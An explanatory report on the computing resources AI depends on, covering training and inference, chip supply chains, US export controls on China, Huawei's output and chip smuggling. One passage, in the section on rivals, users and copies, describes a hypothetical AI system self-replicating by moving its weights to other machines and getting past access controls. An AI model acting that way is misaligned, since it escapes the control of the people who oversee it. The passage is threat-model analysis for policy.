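# What AI systems depend on to run and spread, and whether withholding it limits them

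## What AI systems need, and the argument for withholding it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity and exchange data over networks. A few companies make the chips, and a few own most of them. Some researchers and officials conclude that whoever controls this equipment can limit who develops AI, who uses it, and perhaps whether an AI system could spread on its own. The idea in its present form goes back to a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and the AI developer OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gave the first full account of how a government might use computing hardware to steer AI, and credits T. Hwang with pointing to the hardware's importance in 2018. Whether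 withholding the equipment works depends on what an AI system uses at each stage, and on how easily someone who is refused it can get the same thing elsewhere.

### Training a model

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is nonsense at first. Training is the computation that sets the weights.

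Training a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, works roughly as follows. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into short pieces called tokens. The chips run a stretch of text through the model, which outputs a prediction of the next token. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The chips repeat this process through trillions of tokens. Later rounds use graded tasks, such as coding problems, instead of raw text.

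The computation behind an AI model is nearly all multiplication and addition. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of these operations at once. The best known are the GPUs of the American company Nvidia, which began as graphics processors, and Google's TPUs. One chip has too little memory and speed for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so developers link thousands of them. Each chip handles part of the model or part of the text. Because the chips exchange results at every step, the connections between them are important, and a large training run usually takes place at one site.

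People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure a training run by its total number of operations:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision common in AI. At 40 percent of that rate, 20,000 H100s complete 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs that used more than 10^26 operations.

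The training run that produces the released model is only the last step in development. Denain and Wu, of the research institute Epoch AI, point out that companies first use compute for experiments at various scales, for generating artificial training data, and for models they never release. Most of the developers' work also goes into these earlier steps. Researchers choose the design and decide which experiments get chips, and engineers keep thousands of machines running together.

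Training produces a file of weights that fits on a portable drive, even for a very large model. Anyone who copies the file has the model without repeating the training.

### Answering a request

Running a finished model is called inference. A user's request usually travels over the internet to a data centre. Other software sends requests to the model on the provider's servers through a connection called an API. The chips there run the request through the weights and produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The chips have to read weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed limits how fast the model runs as much as arithmetic speed does. When a model works as an agent, some of its output consists of commands, such as instructions to open a web page or run a program.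 Other software carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, and a single task can take thousands of rounds.

One running copy of an AI system needs far fewer chips than a training run, perhaps a few dozen by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues. Serving millions of people takes many copies, though, and the same paper cites older estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of AI computing. The leading developers devote a larger share to research and development. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes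 clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). A developer that runs short of chips can therefore slow its research to keep its products running, at least for a while.

Training and inference both take place mostly in data centres, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes as warehouses of specialised chips that use as much power as small cities. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which summarises their 2024 paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that inference for customers needs constant internet traffic, while training mostly reads data stored on site. Cutting a data centre's outside connection would immediately stop a chatbot served from it, but might not affect a training run there.

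Whether a developer can cut off access to a model depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, sells access through an API or an app, and can end that access. When a developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### The argument

The case for withholding rests on four premises:

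1. Developing and running AI takes chips, electricity, data centres, network services and developers' work.
2. These resources are scarce, and few companies and states hold them.
3. The holders can refuse them to whomever they choose.
4. Whoever meets a refusal cannot find a substitute in time.

If all four are true, the holders can limit the spread of AI. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute with oil. Oil was scarce, concentrated and controllable in the Second World War, and the American embargo of 1941 left Japan short of it. The essay argues that the production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the case against withholding, because Japan responded to the embargo by seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

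Counting can largely settle whether AI needs these resources and whether few hold them, and the counts given later support both claims for chips. It is harder to establish that holders can and will refuse to supply a resource, and that nobody can replace it in time. A holder may have no legal power to refuse, may not know who the real customer is, or may want the money. Older chips, chips rented in another country, a free model or more efficient software may be good enough for the purpose even if they are worse than the original. The purpose also determines how much a delay matters. A delay of one year could decide a race between two companies but mean little to a government that plans over twenty. The real cases, from US export controls on chips to experiments in which models copy themselves, mostly test the premises about refusal and substitution.

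### Rivals, users and copies

The spread of AI, or proliferation, covers three quite different events, and they do not need the same resources.

Rival developers and states may build comparable models of their own. This is the most demanding route because it takes large clusters of chips for months, plus earlier experiments and the people to run them. Hardware controls therefore have the most scope to limit it. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could instead steal a closed model's weights and avoid the cost of training it.

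People who use a model that others have built only need to run it (inference), not train it. If the model is closed, the developer or a cloud company can refuse them an account. Open-weight models don't require an account, and a regulator would struggle to find the machine running a single copy because it uses little compute.

An AI system may also copy itself. Self-replication means that the system transfers its weights and software to another machine and starts the copy there. Sastry and colleagues raise this as a possibility for future models, which might hack their way through networks like a computer worm. They add that a model in use inside its developer's own offices could be the more dangerous case, because it may have an easier path to its own weights. Such a system would need a machine with enough memory, a network connection and some way past the access controls. It would not need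 a training cluster, and it would not have to buy anything from a chip seller who could say no. (Whether people could simply unplug it is a dispute of its own.)

A measure can limit one kind of spread without affecting another. An export ban that slows a rival's next training run, for example, has no effect on weights people have already downloaded.

### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues start from the usual list of ingredients: data, algorithms and compute, with human talent needed for all of them. They argue that compute is the one a government could control, because of four properties.

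Large concentrations of AI compute are hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Amazon had announced when they wrote, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. Using only satellite images, permits and similar public data, Epoch AI had by September 2026 mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. But more than half was still unmapped, and satellite images don't show which model a data centre is running. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that an owner might put a data centre underground.

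Computing power is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. While one customer occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, and the owner can always cut the power or disconnect the network. Methods and datasets are harder to withhold once someone has published them, because copying them costs next to nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

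Computing power can be measured by counting chips and looking up their speed. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure uses rated speeds, and actual performance can differ considerably. Talent has no comparable measure, and the nearest is a count of citations.

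And its supply is concentrated, with several steps of production in the hands of one or two firms.

The paper rates each ingredient, and also the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
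| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Much of the paper's strategy follows from the bottom row. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but the finished model is hard to detect and measure. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to act during development, while the project still depends on a large amount of hardware that is hard to hide. They argue that regulating only the use of models would come too late for the worst risks.

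Heim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the argument for withholding compute, including two that concern substitutes for it. First, some dangerous systems may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, around a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Second, better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability. They respond to the second point that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as more compute keeps giving better results. IAPS similarly argues that when algorithms improve, researchers also train bigger models, so nobody ever has enough compute.

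That reply holds for a race, where the aim is to be ahead. It is much weaker when the aim is to keep others from gaining a particular ability. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Just over 1 percent of them could do the ten-week training run of 10^26 operations worked out above, a size no publicly known model had reached when the 2024 paper appeared. Many companies can now do a run that only the largest could do in 2024.

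### From the lithography machine to the server

The supply chain for AI chips begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly reproduce it.

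ASML's most important customer is TSMC in Taiwan, which carries out about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. A logic die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply this memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. Other firms build the packaged chips into servers, which the buyer installs in a data centre with power, cooling and network equipment.

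The logic die in an AI chip leaves fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping. Installation can take weeks or months more.

Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded. Memory then became the main bottleneck, and the shortage is expected to last through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers took over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. This difference matters for withholding because phones and PCs also use advanced logic, so an AI chip designer who needs more can outbid a phone maker. Designers had almost no other buyers to outbid for high-bandwidth memory, so getting more meant waiting for new production lines.

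### Who owns the chips, and who rents them

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to around 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI also found that the capacity added each quarter has doubled roughly every nine months since 2024, so any fixed amount of compute soon becomes a small share of the total.

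Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American companies known as hyperscalers because they have the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter of the world total, and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 percent. These estimates draw on financial reports and analysts' figures and leave out smuggled chips, but only very large errors would change the overall pattern.

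OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, mostly rent their compute. OpenAI gets it chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets it from Amazon and Google, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of some 1.2 million H100s. The five best-equipped developers are these two, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), and the AI divisions of Google and Meta, and together they probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest is used to rank posts and advertisements, run open-weight models, and serve many smaller developers. Anyone who wanted to control all AI compute would therefore have to deal with far more than five developers.

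Cloud companies have considerable power in principle over the AI developers that rent their chips, and some of them also sell Anthropic's models. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reported that Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 48 percent in the first nine months of 2026. A cloud company that dropped Anthropic could therefore deprive it of both chips and customers. But the company would also lose one of its largest buyers, since Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more. So far, companies that hold chips have preferred to sell access to them, even to competitors. In 2026 xAI, which develops its own frontier models, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the price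 of Colossus 1 and part of a second site at up to $15 billion a year.

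## US export controls on AI chips for China

The largest attempt to withhold compute came from a government, because cloud companies and chip makers have usually preferred to sell it. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time officials refused applications by default. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the controls are meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. They therefore apply to both training models and serving them to users, but have affected the two quite differently.

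The rules also cover chips made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but it uses American equipment and software, and the US government claims authority over advanced chips made with those tools anywhere in the world. A Chinese company therefore cannot legally avoid the controls by designing its own AI chip and ordering it from TSMC.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule barred chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It applied only to chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 at AI arithmetic but exchanged data more slowly. These sales were legal for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and built on V3 to make R1, which brought the company worldwide attention in January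 2025.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of connection speed, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fast memory but was much slower at arithmetic. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office in January 2025, would have extended licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies would have kept buying freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained barred, and most other countries would have faced a limit on how many advanced chips they could import. One purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it,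 but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it, so the country limits never restricted anyone.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put this into law on 15 January. For chips up to about the H200's level, officials now decide each application on its merits. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone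 who would use the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Because the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan, the government can also collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

Some of these conditions are easy to check at an American port, but *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the licence terms are difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

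### How a threshold decides which chips are covered

The rules give each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 2,000 times 8, or 16,000. Multiplying by the bit length makes scores comparable across chips, since a chip typically runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones.

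Under the October 2023 rule, a chip needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also need one if it packs its computing power into a small area of silicon. Without that second test, a seller could split one powerful chip into several small ones for the buyer to recombine. The January 2026 rule added a higher threshold. Exports to China get case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

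| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 16,000 | 3,350 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, then again from that summer |
| H200 | 16,000 | 4,800 | Barred until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Barred |

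The export threshold measured a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory speed, which also affects how useful the chip is. The H20 scores less than a sixth as high as the H100 on that measure, yet its memory is faster. That made it weak for training but good for inference, which depends heavily on memory speed.

A per-chip limit also doesn't cap the total computing power that companies can buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls. Using many weak chips takes more power and networking, and the connections between them limit how well they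 train a large model, but a company can still use them to run AI for many users.

### China's own chips

Withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones in the same numbers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, and the United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024.

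China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most important equipment for making advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and can introduce defects, so the factory produces fewer working chips. In its comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-produced process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030, because China probably won't have its own extreme ultraviolet machine before then.

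Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 control took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has adapted its designs to the shortage. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of them with slower, more plentiful memory. Those chips are meant for reading users' requests, a part of inference where memory speed matters less. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest depend on memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

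Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, roughly four times as many as Huawei, and each is far more powerful than Huawei's. In H100-equivalents, Huawei will make about 880,000 and Nvidia about 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute. Epoch AI's upper estimate is 6 percent. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

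Most early forecasts of Huawei's production were too low. In December 2025, McGuire noted that the Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, and tested 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for Huawei alone. The conclusion that Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia still holds, because even McGuire's aggressive case put Huawei at only 5 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Foreign parts also explain some of the higher output. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million AI chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 figure is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can produce than it seems.

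Comparing China's chip production with Nvidia's shows who is ahead, but it can obscure how much computing power China will have in absolute terms. Epoch AI works through an optimistic case in which China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. But the whole world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025. Export controls could therefore keep China behind the US and still leave it able, a few years late, to do anything American companies did in 2025.

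### How much compute China has

According to Epoch AI, China had just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the five American hyperscalers, and its share had been falling. This figure excludes smuggled chips and servers that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which are substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent is in the United States.

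It is unclear how much of this gap the controls caused. McGuire notes that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before 2022, which suggests that without the controls Chinese companies would own at least twice what they have. They would probably still have lost ground, because American companies have spent so heavily since. According to McGuire, American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors because China lacks chips. But Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would buy fewer chips even without the controls.

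*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, estimated from them how much power the buildings could use, and worked out which Huawei chips would fill that capacity when each building opened. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but the largest in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

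Yet 81,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of compute by the standards of 2024. They could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days at 40 percent of peak speed, or in five weeks at 20 percent. If China lacks models trained on that scale, a shortage of chips does not explain it.

Efficiency is a problem, though, because a large training run needs software that keeps tens of thousands of chips working in step. Huawei's programming software, CANN, has not had the years of correction by the field's most demanding users that Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, has had. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

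### The H200: allowed by Washington, held up by Beijing

The H200 decision could have changed these numbers quickly. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any one year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 3 million of them would also have roughly quadrupled the computing power that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

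The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips. That is at most a million chips in total, and the Chinese government required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. AsiaOne reported that by early November several internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. The known deliveries come to some tens of thousands of chips, a few percent of what Chinese companies already had.

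Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy a limited number of the US chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This was a sensible way to divide a scarce supply, since Huawei's chips are worst at training. It also steered inference, the larger and faster-growing part of the market, to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

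On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a day after Washington issued a new rule on Chinese use of chips in other countries.

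Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they got. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. A worldwide memory shortage accounts for some of that rise, but companies with adequate Chinese substitutes would not pay such prices.

### Less capable, or less widely used?

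Observers report that Chinese models lag American ones by much less than the difference in compute would suggest. The five American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies together, and McGuire puts the growth in compute for a frontier training run at 4.2 times a year. At that rate, the leader's training runs become 14 times larger in log 14 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.8 years, so Chinese models would be almost two years behind if compute alone determined the lag. This calculation is crude, since no company puts its whole stock into one run. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, treated a gap of up to nine months as a serious deterioration.

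Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers read the same published research as everyone else and have become very good at getting more out of each chip. They also had compute that the 5 percent figure omits, and some trained on the outputs of American models. Each factor lessens the effect of withholding chips, but nobody has determined how much each contributed.

Chinese developers have complained of shortages. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. The paper says that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek has some reason to blame its equipment for trailing competitors, but the claim is more believable because it admits a specific weakness in a paper meant to advertise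 the model. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers at the frontier, probably by months.

Serving users has been easier than training models. A developer can split inference among many modest machines, and users still get answers if those machines are slow, whereas a training run that keeps crashing produces nothing. Huawei's disadvantage is also smaller for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Huawei chip with high-bandwidth memory, if it costs around $20,000, gives about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though only about a third as much arithmetic. The controls have not kept AI from the Chinese public. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper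 *Global Times*, reports an estimate by China's official internet research centre that over 700 million people in the country had tried generative AI by the middle of 2026.

However, the number of people who have tried a chatbot doesn't measure how much compute each of them gets, and an agent working on a long task needs far more than someone asking for a recipe. Compute for each user has begun to run short. On 15 November 2026, DeepSeek began limiting how much people could chat on its website and app. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis of how Chinese AI companies keep growing despite a shortage of compute, also reports that new models were coming more slowly and that several companies were turning to applications for growth. American companies limit heavy users too, so one cap is weak evidence about export controls. But when a developer has to divide its compute between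 its users and its next model, a shortage will affect both, whichever one regulators meant to limit.

### A lasting lead, or a push towards self-reliance

McGuire argues that the controls should stay because they are working. In McGuire's view, compute is the one part of AI in which the United States has a large advantage, since China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. That advantage is growing, because demand for compute is rising exponentially and Huawei's output is not. Selling H200s to China would give up the advantage, and would also let Chinese firms build data centres in other countries, a market that American companies have had almost to themselves.

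Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. He told an interviewer in April that conceding it was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but his argument is worth considering on its merits. As long as Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, they depend on an American supplier, and Washington can threaten to cut them off. Once it bans sales, it can no longer use that threat. A ban also gives Huawei a captive market, whose customers find the faults in its chips and software and pay for the next generation. The Commerce Department used a version of this argument when it allowed sales of the H200. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology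 ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two Chinese designers were set to dominate sales for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of that market. Market share can be misleading, though, because Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia left, even if Huawei made no more chips. China's self-reliance depends on how many good chips its factories produce, and the controls on tools and memory limit that number whether or not Nvidia sells in China.

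The events of 2026 also weaken the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent. Washington offered the H200, but Beijing let in only a small number because it did not want the dependence. Soon after the rule came out, IST had concluded that the sales did not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips. That push began before the controls, and the Chinese government set up a national fund for chip investment in 2014. The events are also hard to reconcile with McGuire's claim that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips, since Beijing restricted the better chip too when it became available. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but it left 600,000 useful chips in a warehouse, so it seems to want self-reliance enough to accept the lost time.

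China also has leverage over the United States. SemiAnalysis reports that China responded to American trade restrictions by cutting off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart those shipments. Oil-starved Japan went to war in 1941, but China had a less drastic option because it holds scarce resources of its own.

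### Evidence that would separate the two views

Supporters and opponents of the controls both expect Chinese chips to improve, so news of a better Huawei chip doesn't show which side is right. They disagree about how fast the chips will improve and whether the controls are causing the improvement.

If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's production will depend heavily on Chinese memory makers from 2027, as the stock of foreign memory runs out, and its output will stay at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei instead makes several million chips a year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that would show that the controls delayed China much less than their supporters believe. So would a Chinese company training a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips without long delays.

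The cause is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. One useful comparison is with older kinds of chip, which Chinese companies can buy freely abroad. If Beijing subsidises factories for those just as heavily, it would probably have backed Huawei even without the controls. Chinese companies' orders would also be evidence if both governments let them buy whatever chips they wanted. Epoch AI expects that most would still train on Western chips for at least the next few years, so a company that chose Huawei at a fair price would be good evidence for Huang's fear.

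How far Chinese models lag behind American ones may be the best measure of the export controls' effect, but only once Chinese developers lose the other sources of compute and training data that have kept the lag short. Tao cites forecasts that the lag will grow through 2027 as Washington and American developers close off those sources. If it is still only a few months once they are closed off, the chips mattered less than either side has supposed.

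## Smuggled chips and servers rented abroad

The estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute excludes smuggled chips and servers rented abroad. Together, these may provide about half of the computing power Chinese companies use. Until late 2026, smuggling was illegal but poorly policed, and renting was mostly legal. In November 2026, the US government acted against both.

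### Diversion, subsidiaries and rental

Diversion begins with a sale that looks legal. A company in a country that may import advanced chips orders servers, supposedly for its own use, and sells them to brokers who send them to China. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders and receives far more AI chips than its business seems to need. In March 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm called OBON had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, while all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred.

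A Chinese company can also buy chips through a company it controls abroad. US rules require a licence for sales to any business whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the business is, so an openly owned subsidiary needs one to order H100s for a site in Singapore. But the seller has to know who the parent is, and this can be unclear if the Chinese company uses nominal owners or funds the buyer with a large loan instead of holding shares.

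Chinese developers can use the chips without owning them by renting access abroad. A non-Chinese company buys the chips, installs them in, say, Malaysia, and lets a Chinese developer use them over the internet, so no chip enters China. The US government had held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power this way is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, so the export controls didn't apply. IST called remote access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the chips.

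One well-documented rental involves INF Tech, a Chinese AI company. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, traces the chips from Nvidia to a server builder in Silicon Valley and then to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, which together hold about 2,300 Blackwell chips.

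### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's compute and about a third of the compute in China. It is also roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

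Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed every alleged diversion it could find in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

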